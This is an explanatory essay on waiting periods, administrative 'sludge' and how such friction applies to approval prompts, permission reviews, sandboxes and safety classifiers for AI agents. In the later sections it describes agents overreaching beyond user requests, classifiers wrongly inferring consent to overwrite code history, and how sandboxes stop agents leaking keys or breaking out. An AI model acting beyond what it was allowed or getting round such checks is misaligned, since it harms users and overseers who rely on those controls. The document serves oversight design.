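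The FCA's *Guaranteed Asset Protection insurance* (2015) set out rules that took effect that September. Dealers had to give customers written information, including that other companies sold the same cover, and wait two clear days before completing the sale. A customer in a hurry could buy sooner by contacting the dealer the next day, so the wait restrained sellers more than buyers.

The FCA's own economists, Brauner, Charles and colleagues (2018), later measured the results in *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention*, using sales records from 41 firms for the two years on either side of the change. Like the gun researchers, they used difference-in-differences, comparing add-on GAP insurance with add-on cover for damaged tyres and wheels, which the rules did not affect. Sales of the two had followed similar trends before 2015.

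Add-on sales were an estimated 20 per cent or so lower than they would otherwise have been. The actual fall was only 6 per cent in the first year, and sales then nearly recovered, but car buyers were borrowing much more at the time, which should have pushed sales up.

| Outcome | What the FCA expected | What the evaluation found |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on sales | 10% to 32.5% lower | 16% to 23% lower |
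| Add-on prices | unchanged, or up to 17% lower | 2% to 3% lower |
| Separate sellers' share of all GAP sales | 33% to 40% | 8%, up from 6% |

The first two findings are estimates of what the rules caused, though Brauner and colleagues urge caution about the price estimate. The third is only a before-and-after comparison. Extra sales by separate sellers could account for at most 13 per cent of the lost add-on sales, so most of the customers behind those lost sales seem to have bought no GAP insurance.

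The economists think most of these people did not need the insurance, given how poor value it was. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how many did, because drivers who decided against it look the same in sales records as drivers who wanted it but never got round to buying it.

They also could not separate the effect of the wait from the effect of the written information. In a 2018 survey of 1,000 car buyers, 63 per cent of add-on customers believed that the sale had closed on the day the dealer first mentioned the insurance. Some dealers may have ignored the wait, though the FCA found no sign of widespread non-compliance, and some customers may have remembered the day they made up their minds. Half had decided before they bought the car, so a pause could do little for them. Others used the time to shop around. The share of add-on customers who did so rose from 17 per cent in a 2014 survey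 to 45 per cent in the 2018 survey, although the two surveys recruited people differently.

Brauner and colleagues estimate that consumers gain £26 million to £28 million a year. The rules cost firms £5 million to £8 million at the start and about £1 million a year after that. Their estimate of the benefit depends partly on assuming that a fifth of the original customers did not need the insurance. The FCA had assumed a tenth before the change. Using the lower figure would probably shrink the benefit but not remove it.

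The fall of about a fifth in sales is far larger than the cancellation rates most sellers reported to Sovern. It is the best evidence here that a pause before a deal does more than a right to undo it, especially as many GAP customers already had such a right. The comparison is imperfect because the products and countries differ and the British rules combined the wait with new information. The wait also did not fix all of the market's problems, and the FCA intervened again in 2024. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner's *GAP insurance* (2026) deals with complaints that this later action left people unable to buy the insurance for a time.

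### A day's wait before a risky investment

The FCA has since applied the idea to high-risk investments such as peer-to-peer loans and cryptoassets. A new customer who asks a firm to show them a specific offer must wait at least 24 hours to see it. The firm must then let the customer choose whether to continue or leave, and give both options equal prominence.

There is much less evidence about this wait. Before introducing it, the FCA ran online experiments on ways to slow investors down. In one, described in the FCA's *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments*, people who wanted to certify themselves as eligible investors faced a time delay, checkboxes and boxes for entering evidence. Delias, Farghly and colleagues report in *Improving outcomes for consumers considering investing in high-risk investments* that adding such decision points reduced the number who certified themselves. The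 experiment shows that extra steps can deter people, but not how many real investors a full day's wait deters or how much money it saves them.

After the rules took effect, the FCA's *Financial Promotions for high-risk investments* (2023) reviewed 13 firms' compliance and found that all had introduced the wait, but several weakened the customer's choice at the end of it. Some offered no explicit option to leave or made it less prominent than the option to continue. The review's list of poor practices includes asking customers "are you sure?" only when they try to leave.

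A year later, the FCA's *Assessing firms' compliance with 'back end' cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) described similar faults at crypto firms. Some firms also let customers deposit money during the 24-hour waiting period without explaining the withdrawal fees. Customers who have already deposited money have to act, and perhaps pay, to back out, which makes the waiting period close to a cancellation period.

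Neither review counted how many customers dropped out. That figure would be useful now, because the FCA's *Expanding consumer access to investments* (2026) announced in October that the regulator would review its promotion rules for high-risk investments.

Compulsory waits can also anger the people they are meant to help. In 1974 Congress made American home buyers wait at least 12 days between receiving certain disclosures and completing the purchase. Some purchases took much longer to complete, and Sovern notes a suspicion that lenders stalled to discredit the law. Buyers mobbed Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers football game, chanting "down with RESPA", the law's abbreviation. The rules later shortened the wait to one business day. Some of the investment firms in the 2023 review found that explaining the delay at the start reduced frustration.

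### Trial permissions for AI agents

Suppose a manager lets an AI agent write to the customer database for a one-week trial, after which the access becomes a standing permission unless someone revokes it. Like a consumer's cancellation period, the trial has the weaker default, because the access continues if nobody acts. By the end of the week, the team may have built its routine around the agent. Revoking the access would then mean extra work, and the manager would have to admit that approving it was a mistake. If managers overestimate their readiness to revoke access, as buyers overestimate their readiness to cancel, calling it a trial may also have led the manager to approve access they would otherwise have refused.

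The stronger design ends the access after a week unless someone confirms it. The inequality above shows when this is worthwhile. Lapsing is the better default for write access to a database, because employees can correct records by hand for a day or two if the permission lapses by mistake, but the company could lose the records if a bad permission survives. It may be the worse default for an agent that blocks fraudulent payments, because a forgotten renewal would let the fraud through.

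The details that weakened consumer protections could also weaken a trial. A reviewer learns little from a week in which the agent barely touches the database, just as buyers learned little before their goods arrived. A notice in a log file may work no better than small print, so someone should tell the reviewer directly when a decision is due. The team should also keep its old way of correcting records until that decision, because removing it earlier resembles taking a deposit during the wait. A form that requires a written justification for ending the trial, but not for extending it, favours extension.

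A security engineer whose job includes reviewing permissions may be less prone to inertia than a homeowner who has ordered a new kitchen. A company can check this in its own records by counting how many trial permissions it has revoked. If it has revoked almost none, the trials may all have gone well, or nobody may have reviewed them. To find out which, the company could ask an engineer who had no part in the approvals to re-examine a random sample of the permissions that became permanent.

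## Sludge and who gives up when a process is made harder

Legislators create waiting periods and cancellation periods so that people can reconsider. Forms, queues and demands for evidence can reduce requests without changing anyone's mind, because some people give up. Whether this improves safety depends on who gives up.

The economist Richard Thaler defined the term "sludge", according to The Marketing Society. He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had earlier coined "nudge" for small changes in presentation that steer people towards a choice without forbidding the others. Sludge was the harmful counterpart, and included hidden subscriptions, long fine print and red tape. In *Sludge Audits*, Sunstein defines it as excessive or unjustified friction, so calling a form sludge in this sense requires first weighing what the form achieves. The word also has a wider sense that includes justified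 friction, and a form that is sludge in that sense may still be worth having.

Sludge can protect privacy, give officials useful information and direct benefits to the people who need them most. In *Sludge and Ordeals* (2019), Sunstein finds most of these arguments for sludge much weaker in practice than in principle.

### How a tedious procedure can sort applicants

*Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) gives a well-known economic version of the argument about need. It considers a government that wants to help people in need but cannot observe need directly. The government could impose an "ordeal", a burden that applicants must bear to qualify and that directly benefits no one. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of well-being from a payment and another would gain only 10. If the procedure takes 11 units from each, the second will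 not apply, while the first will apply and still gain 89. The government has separated them without examining either, but the needier applicant has lost 11 units to the procedure.

A burden screens applicants well only if it is substantially harder on impostors than on the intended recipients. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggest that compulsory menial work might qualify, because people with a concealed income would give up much more to do it than people with few alternatives.

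The same form can meet this condition in one place but not in another. Suppose a benefit is worth $500 to each of two applicants, one poor and one financially comfortable, and the agency wants to help only the poor one. The burden on each applicant is the number of hours the form takes multiplied by what an hour is worth to that person.

| Applicant | Hours needed | Value of an hour | Burden | Result |
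|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both fill in forms equally fast** | | | | |
| Poor | 10 | $10 | $100 | applies |
| Comfortable | 10 | $60 | $600 | gives up |
| **The poor applicant struggles with forms** | | | | |
| Poor | 60 | $10 | $600 | gives up |
| Comfortable | 2 | $60 | $120 | applies |

In the lower half, the poor applicant has an illness that makes paperwork slow, while the comfortable one fills in similar forms at work, so the poor applicant gives up. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) shows that Nichols and Zeckhauser's model gives this opposite result if applying takes mental effort instead of time. Applications fall by half in both cases, so an agency that only counted applications could not tell a good screen from a bad one.

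### When Social Security offices closed

Deshpande and Li tested the theory on American disability benefits. Local offices of the Social Security Administration help people complete their applications, but examiners elsewhere make the medical decisions. Closing an office therefore makes applying harder but doesn't change the standard for approval. The agency has closed 118 offices since 2000, partly because of budget cuts, and did not intend the closures to screen applicants.

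The agency might have closed offices where applications were already falling. To allow for this, Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Local conditions helped predict which offices would close but not when, so the timing was close to random.

Applications fell by 10 per cent and awards by 16 per cent, and neither had recovered two years later. The share of applicants who succeeded therefore fell by about 6 per cent (0.845/0.900 is about 0.94), whereas it would have risen if mainly weak applicants had dropped out. Each zip code lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards a quarter, so roughly four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with a little over half of applications in the comparison areas.

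The closures reduced applications by only 5 per cent among people whose claims never succeeded and by only 3 per cent among those with the most severe, permanent conditions. Applications fell by 34 per cent among people who won only on appeal, and by 17 per cent among those who won at once but whose condition might improve. The fall was also larger among people who had not finished high school (14 per cent) than among college graduates (5 per cent).

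One weakness is that some of the lost awards might belong to people who still applied, but with weaker applications because they had less help from office staff in describing their conditions. Deshpande and Li think this is unlikely to matter much, because examiners return incomplete applications, but they cannot rule it out.

The added burden looks small for such a large effect. The average wait at the nearest office rose by about five minutes, processing took three days longer, and the drive took ten minutes longer. The researchers estimate that congestion explains 54 per cent of the fall in applications, distance explains only 4 per cent, and other difficulties of switching offices explain the rest. Applications also fell in areas around the neighbouring offices, because those offices had become busier. A company that sends more requests to the same reviewers could likewise discourage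 teams whose own procedure has not changed.

Whether the closures screened out the right people depends on whom the programme is for. Under the government's current standard, Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. If only people with the most severe conditions deserve benefits, the costs fall to 0.4 times the savings. They also cite an experiment in Indonesia in which requiring households to apply in person for a welfare programme mostly deterred richer ones, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict.

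### Paperwork before a prescription

American insurers often refuse to pay for an expensive drug until the patient's doctor fills in a form justifying it. Insurers use this requirement, called prior authorisation, to reduce spending. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) studied it among older people on low incomes in Medicare, the public health insurance programme. These patients pay almost nothing for covered drugs, so paperwork is the main obstacle to getting them.

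Medicare assigns many of them to a random insurance plan if they do not pick one, and 91 per cent of those in the study stayed in their assigned plan. Some plans require authorisation for a drug that others cover without it. The researchers could therefore compare similar people in the same region and year who differed, by chance, in whether their doctor had to request authorisation.

The requirement reduced use of a drug by 26.9 per cent. About half of the patients who went without it took a related drug instead, and the other half took none. Across the programme, the restrictions saved about $96 per person a year in drug spending and cost about $10 in paperwork. The $10 estimate is less certain because the researchers had to take the cost of each request from earlier studies.

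A net saving of $86 is only worthwhile if the drugs patients went without were worth less than that to them. Brot and colleagues estimated that value from how a similar group responded when prices fell to almost nothing. The loss was about $56 per person a year if the patients who gave up were those who valued the drugs least, and about $207 if they were a random selection. The paperwork was worthwhile only under the first assumption, and the study could not establish which assumption is closer to the truth.

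Its evidence on health was too imprecise to distinguish serious harm from real benefit. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 29 per cent of doctors reported a serious adverse event tied to prior authorisation, according to AcademyHealth (2026). The association campaigns against prior authorisation, and such a survey cannot show how often these events occur.

Brot and colleagues also simulated extending the requirement to every drug. The extra paperwork would cost more than it saved, because doctors would fill in forms for all the patients who were going to get their medicine anyway. Insurers seem to have avoided this by applying the requirement to expensive drugs with few users. A company could follow the same rule by reserving a long review for rare and dangerous permissions.

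### Giving up and being refused

Two other studies come closer to showing who gives up. *Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden* (Alpert and Sun, 2025) examines the use of drugs for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in Pennsylvania's Medicaid programme for people on low incomes. Some plans there require authorisation only for children above or below a certain age, so the study compares children on either side of the cut-off. The requirement made children 14.7 per cent less likely to use the drugs.

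Alpert and Sun also obtained the insurers' approval criteria. A patient who meets the criteria should get the drug once the doctor sends the form, so any fall in use among these patients must come from the hassle. They found that hassle explained more of the total fall than screening out unsuitable patients did.

*Screening Through Soft Spending Limits* (Gandhi and Shi, 2025) separates patients whom Medicare refused from patients who never asked. In 2006 Medicare introduced a yearly limit of $1,740 per patient on physical therapy, with exceptions if the provider could document a medical need. Spending fell by 8 per cent. Refusals accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the savings, and the rest came from patients who stopped just short of the limit.

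The researchers measured need by predicting, from patients' medical histories, how much therapy each would have received without the limit. Refusals rose much more for patients with low predicted need, but the share who stopped without asking rose about equally at every level of need. The screening by need therefore came from Medicare's decisions, not from the burden of asking. Gandhi and Shi found no sign that patients' health suffered, though insurance claims do not record pain or how well someone can walk.

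These results support Brot and colleagues' suggestion that a burden sorts people better when it draws out information than when it is merely unpleasant. A doctor's form can be unpleasant and also provide information, but only the information helps a reviewer tell patients apart.

### How to carry out a sludge audit

Sunstein wants companies and public bodies to conduct regular "sludge audits" of their own procedures. An auditor could review how a company handles requests to let AI agents write to its databases.

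The auditor first lists every step a team must take, including unofficial ones such as finding out which form to use. The auditor then times each step, recording hours of work separately from days of waiting, and counts how many teams gave up there and how many a reviewer refused. This count requires a record of every team that starts, because a log of completed requests omits teams that gave up.

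Finally, the auditor compares the result with the purpose of each step. An engineer who does not know the outcome of the requests could rate how dangerous each one was. Suppose 100 teams start the process and the engineer rates 25 of their requests as dangerous.

| Step | Work | Wait | Teams lost | Dangerous requests among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a six-page justification | 8 hours | none | 20 | 5 |
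| Restore the database from a backup | an hour to a week | none | 15 | 12 |
| Queue for a reviewer | none | 9 days | 10 | 1 |
| Reviewer's decision | 1 hour | 1 day | 5 | 4 |

On these invented figures, 50 requests succeed, of which three are dangerous. The justification requirement reduces the number of requests but not the share that are dangerous, since a quarter of those it removes are dangerous, the same share as at the start. The queue removes nine sound requests for each dangerous one. The backup test and the reviewer do most of the useful screening.

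If the company dropped the justification and the queue, and the other two steps stopped the same proportions as before, about four dangerous requests would get through instead of three, and about 70 sound requests instead of 47. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one dangerous request can do, which a count of hours and drop-outs does not measure. The audit also misses teams that heard about the procedure and never started, so the auditor should interview some of them.

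### Which teams a uniform burden favours

Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument has a gap when applied to AI. In a benefits programme, the applicant who gains most has the strongest reason to persist, and is often the person the government most wants to help. A team's persistence shows only how much it wants an AI agent to have access. If the agent corrupts records, much of the loss falls on customers, who had no say in whether the team persisted.

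Persistence also depends on staff and money. Gandhi and Shi found that among patients with equal medical need, Medicare was 55 per cent more likely to refuse those who used small providers. Large providers had more patients near the limit, so they learned faster which documents Medicare wanted. Poorer patients and those from ethnic minorities were refused more often, mainly because they were more likely to use small providers.

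An AI company could make the same mistake. A large product team that has filed 30 requests knows what reviewers like to read and may employ someone to write its requests. Two engineers who want permission for an agent to correct a single table may give up on the same form, even though their request is safer.

Language models may soon remove much of the burden of writing. In *From Gatekeeping to Audits*, Sun, Alpert and Jeon note that providers and insurers increasingly use generative AI to automate both requests and decisions in prior authorisation, which raises doubts about this kind of gatekeeping. They are studying audits of providers as an alternative. If a team can produce a six-page justification in a minute, a long form will deter hardly anyone, and a well-written justification will be little evidence that the team took care over it.

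### Tying the burden to evidence of safety

A company can avoid some of these problems by asking teams for evidence instead of effort. The backup test meets Nichols and Zeckhauser's condition, if dangerous requests are treated as the impostors, because it takes the most time for teams without working backups. A team that does the extra work also ends up with a working backup, which makes its request safer even if the company approves it unchanged.

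The reviewer should watch the database restoration or repeat it, because a rule that accepted a ticked box instead would mostly test whether teams know which box to tick. Under the therapy limit, providers only had to add a billing code to confirm that they had the right documents, and in 2006 Medicare paid in full 16 per cent of the claims that lacked the required code.

A small team with a safe request may lack the equipment to prove that the request is safe. The company could lend the team a test database and an engineer for an afternoon. Social Security's local offices provided similar help, which made applying easier without lowering the medical standard.

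A company could adapt Gandhi and Shi's method to find out whether the backup test sorts requests by risk. An independent engineer would rate requests from before and after the test was introduced as low or high risk. Suppose 10 per cent of requests in each group used to fail or be withdrawn. If that figure rises to 15 per cent for low-risk requests and 60 per cent for high-risk ones, the test is sorting by risk. If it rises to 40 per cent in both groups, the test is only reducing volume. The company should also compare large and small teams whose requests carry equal risk, because a gap between them would show that the test also gives an advantage to teams with more resources.

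Introducing the test for a random half of teams would be better still, so that other changes in the company did not distort the comparison. The engineer's ratings could also be wrong, so someone should check them against what the agents later do. Deleted databases are too rare to give an answer quickly, but bad edits that engineers have to reverse are more common, and a company could count them within a few months.

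## Approval prompts and permission reviews for AI agents

Someone who supervises an AI agent may face hundreds of requests in a working day, each for a single action and usually while trying to get something else done, whereas a reviewer who watches a team restore its database from a backup is judging only one. Most experiments on how well people handle these approval prompts date from 2026.

### How an action reaches a person

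Suppose the agent that corrects customer records is about to delete some duplicate rows. Software outside the language model checks the command before it runs. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* proposes sorting actions by deny rules first, then allow rules. A deny rule would stop a command to delete a whole table, and an allow rule might let the agent read any table without asking. Neither rule covers deleting duplicate rows, so a person decides. If that person does nothing, the agent waits and the rows stay.

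Blocking is the safer default, but the user wants the work finished. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool.

Users can avoid approval prompts by writing more allow rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had written one for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Anthropic says 5 per cent had allowed every command and another 43 per cent had allowed a programming language such as Python, which is hardly narrower because a Python script can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

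Even a person who read every prompt would miss some dangers. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that many violations lie in a sequence of actions. Reading a customer database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but an agent that does one after the other may be leaking customers' data. Someone who sees only the request to send the email cannot tell whether this is happening.

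### What repetition does to attention

Habituation is the loss of attention to a warning or prompt that someone sees often. Browser makers faced this problem long before anyone supervised an AI agent. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million Chrome and Firefox warnings. In both browsers, people clicked past fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. They clicked past 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate, which are often false alarms, but only 33 per cent of Firefox's.

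People don't ignore every warning, and their design matters a great deal. Firefox remembered a user's earlier decision about a site, so it repeated warnings less often, but it also required more clicks to continue. The field data cannot show how much of the gap came from less habituation and how much from the extra effort.

People who use AI agents describe something similar. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the real share is probably higher. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used the "Always Allow" button simply to get rid of prompts.

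Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93 per cent. These high rates do not by themselves show that users are careless, because an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Anthropic contrasts them with the 39 per cent of proposed plans that users reject. This shows that people push back when they have something substantial to read, but they also reject plans because they would prefer a different design, which has little to do with danger.

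To find out whether anyone is reading, someone has to plant a request that a reader ought to refuse.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic tested approval prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. A classifier, a separate model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and let through six that testers had refused.

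Refusals fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts, which is consistent with habituation. But five in six testers did not refuse the command even near the start, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failure. Some testers may already have been in the habit of clicking through prompts. Others may not have cared what happened to code that wasn't theirs. This is the study's main weakness, because an engineer guarding a live database has more to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the classifier that performed best in the comparison.

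People did better under easier conditions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and payments. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action by hand blocked 60 per cent of these seven. They had few prompts, all in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command in the middle of a coding job.

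Yan's main aim was to test whether people do better if they set rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but blocked only 40 per cent of the overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they mostly approved the prompts that followed. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, they had approved 133.

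The group with rules approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided everything by hand. Part of this gap could arise because participants who chose "never" no longer saw the prompts they would have refused. However, counting the 31 actions that those rules blocked as refusals lowers the figure only to 58 per cent. The experiment does not show why people with rules were more lenient, though writing the rules may have made them feel protected. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison is not fully random.

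Fewer prompts did not make people stricter in Yan's study. In a third group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 54 per cent.

### Confident reviewers who miss the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people review an agent's finished work, which differs from answering prompts but depends on the same attention. Each of 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants corrected it in 28 of 71 cases (39 per cent).

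In 79 per cent of the cases where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor safeguard. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had caught the fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Better Python programmers caught more faults, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

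Participants seemed more attentive after a visible failure, but only briefly. When a hidden fault immediately followed a task in which the checks had visibly failed, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one faultless task came in between, they caught it in one of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a company could take the inexpensive precaution of occasionally planting a harmful request, blocking it if the reviewer approves it, and telling the reviewer afterwards. The planted requests would also measure attention, which approval rates cannot do.

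### A pause with an easy way out

People install the phone app one sec to spend less time on apps such as social media. When they open one of those apps, one sec shows a message, makes them wait briefly and then gives them the option to close it. In a six-week study of 280 users, users closed the app they had opened after 36 per cent of these interruptions. By the end, they also tried to open their chosen apps 37 per cent less often than in the first week. Together, these changes reduced actual openings by 57 per cent.

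A separate online experiment with 500 people tested the parts of the interruption using short video clips. The option to back out had the strongest effect. The delay also reduced viewing, but the message inviting people to reflect did not.

Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) found that over time, users tried to open the apps less often but continued past the pause in a larger share of attempts. They read this as a sign that people had dropped idle attempts and kept intentional ones. That share would also rise if users had become used to the pause. Claude Code's approval rate could likewise rise because users are paying less attention or because the agent is making better requests.

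Many approval prompts make refusing harder than approving. An engineer who refuses to let an agent delete duplicate rows may be left with a stalled agent and the duplicates, while approval takes one click. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing a single action or ruling out a whole approach. The prompt could offer to mark the duplicates as inactive instead, which an engineer can reverse, so that work continues after a refusal.

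The phone results probably overstate what such a change would achieve. Users of one sec wanted to open fewer apps and had chosen the interruption themselves, whereas people who start a coding agent don't want it to do less.

### Sandboxes and classifiers

A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files an agent can change and which servers it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox needs both limits because an agent with unrestricted network access could send secret keys to an outsider, and an agent with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox. The agent works without asking inside the sandbox, and the user sees a prompt only when the agent tries to reach something outside it. In Anthropic's internal testing, sandboxing reduced prompts by 84 per cent.

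The remaining prompts are also more informative, since each one means that the agent is trying to leave its sandbox. But a sandbox cannot replace approval when the task requires acting outside it. For example, an agent can practise on a copy of the customer database, but somebody must still decide what it may do to the live one.

Claude Code's classifier handles actions that a sandbox would either forbid or pass to the user. Reading files needs no check, and neither do edits inside the project folder, which engineers can undo. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A fast, cautious check blocks 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A slower check then reviews only the actions the first one blocked, which lowers the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4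 per cent.

That convenience means more overreach goes undetected. In 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, the fast check alone missed 6.6 per cent, but the two together missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate for the two together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

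When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also concedes that the classifier is arguably worse than manual approval for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

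### Two hundred prompts or five

Suppose a supervisor faces 200 prompts a day and exactly one of the actions is harmful. A company might instead send the supervisor only five of them. The chance of stopping the harmful one is

*P* = *s* × *r*

where *s* is the chance that the supervisor sees it at all and *r* is the chance that they refuse it when they do.

If the supervisor reviews everything, *s* is 1. Anthropic's testers give a rough idea of *r*. If a supervisor refuses a harmful action 17 per cent of the time during the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent during the other 150, and the harmful action is equally likely to come at any prompt, *r* averages 8 per cent. With only five prompts, *r* stays at 17 per cent, but *s* depends on how the company picks the actions to review.

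Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assumes a much better reviewer, who makes no mistakes until reaching a daily capacity *C* and then tires:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far that day. Each review beyond capacity lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20 per cent. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer's average reliability over 200 reviews is 48 per cent.

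| Chance of stopping the harmful action | As attentive as Anthropic's testers | Turan's reviewer, capacity 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews all 200 | 8% | 48% |
| Reviews five, picked at random | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Reviews five, picked by a filter that catches 89% of harmful actions | 15% | 89% |

Cutting the prompts from 200 to five is clearly worthwhile if the company picks the five well, but disastrous if it picks them at random. With either kind of reviewer, five prompts work better than 200 if the harmful action is among the five at least about half the time.

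Filters can remove far fewer reviews when actions are hard to judge. Turan ran the model on 125 actions chosen for that difficulty, and the safest policy sent between 64 and 72 per cent of them to the reviewer. With a reviewer capacity of 50, the best policy let through 22 per cent of dangerous actions, compared with 39 per cent when the reviewer saw everything. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and that no people took part. Cutting 200 reviews to five makes sense only where most actions are plainly routine.

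The table also shows how an inattentive supervisor can undo a good filter. If the filter presents its five picks as ordinary prompts, a supervisor like Anthropic's testers approves most of the harmful ones, and protection falls from 89 per cent to 15 per cent. If the filter instead blocks its picks and the supervisor must take a separate step to release one, an inattentive supervisor leaves the harmful actions blocked. At the error rate Anthropic reports, the filter would wrongly block only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, so the supervisor would have very few to release.

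Someone with only five reviews to do also has time to do them properly. If each review took 10.8 minutes, as long as successful participants needed in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, five would take 54 minutes and 200 would take 36 hours.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a supervisor who rarely has to intervene loses practice and a sense of what the agent is doing, and so is least prepared when intervention is needed. They suggest rotating supervisors, placing friction at strategic points and having people keep doing some of the work themselves. Their position paper draws on decades of automation research but does not test these remedies on AI agents. Still, their argument counts against handing everything to a classifier and expecting an engineer to step in once a month.

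### Reviewing a standing permission

A company decides on standing permissions far less often than on prompts, so it can review each permission much more carefully. The quality of the review depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. A request for "write access to the customer database" gives them almost nothing to judge. A useful request lists the tables and operations, describes how the agent performed on a copy of the database, and includes evidence that the team has restored a backup. Kaptein and colleagues' argument about sequences implies that it should also list every permission the agent already holds. Write access may be much riskier for an agent that also reads messages from strangers, who could hide instructions in them, than for one that can do little else.

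The engineer who wants the agent's help should make the request, and someone who would have to repair any damage should approve or deny it. In the running example, that person is the database administrator. A manager two levels up has more authority but may not know that one of the tables feeds the billing system.

People seem willing to grant narrow permissions if the software offers them. *Options, Not Clicks* compared an ordinary "Always Allow" button, which gave the agent unlimited use of a tool, with one that covered only a particular kind of action or resource. Participants chose the limited button in 46 per cent of cases, about 3.5 times as often as the unlimited one. They therefore granted more standing permissions, but narrower ones. The study had only 16 participants and six tasks, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

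Some tools use a record of past approvals to suggest a standing permission. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. If someone has clicked "allow" 30 times without reading, a standing permission based on those clicks would keep authorizing actions that person never considered.

The grant should lapse on a set date unless someone renews it, for the reasons that emerged from trial permissions. But each renewal is another prompt for reviewers. Suppose a company has 40 agents with five standing permissions each. If all 200 permissions expire every 30 days, reviewers face nine or ten renewals per working day. If they expire every week, reviewers face 40 a day and will soon approve them without reading them. The company could set a shorter expiry for write access than for read access, and let any permission that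 an agent has not used for a month lapse without a renewal prompt.

### From reading to acting alone

Many companies prefer to widen an agent's permissions in steps. The names vary, but the order is usually much the same.

| Step | What the agent does with a wrong address in the database |
|---|---|
| Read only | Reports the error |
| Suggest | Drafts a correction for an engineer to enter |
| Act with approval | Enters the correction after a person allows it |
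| Act alone | Enters the correction under a standing permission |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two forms of approval that Amazon Web Services offers. The user can either confirm a proposed action as it stands or take back control and change the details before it runs. According to the same document, Microsoft argues that people should review only the actions with higher impact or more uncertainty.

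Vendors recommend such schemes but have published little about how often agents cause damage at each step, or whether agents that moved up gradually do better than agents that started at the top. The thresholds for moving up are mostly matters of judgement. A company might promote an agent after 500 corrections without a bad one, but the true rate of bad corrections could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or six a day for an agent that makes 1,000 corrections a day. This is because an agent that makes bad corrections at a rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of making none in *n* attempts, and setting that chance to 5 per cent gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean corrections.

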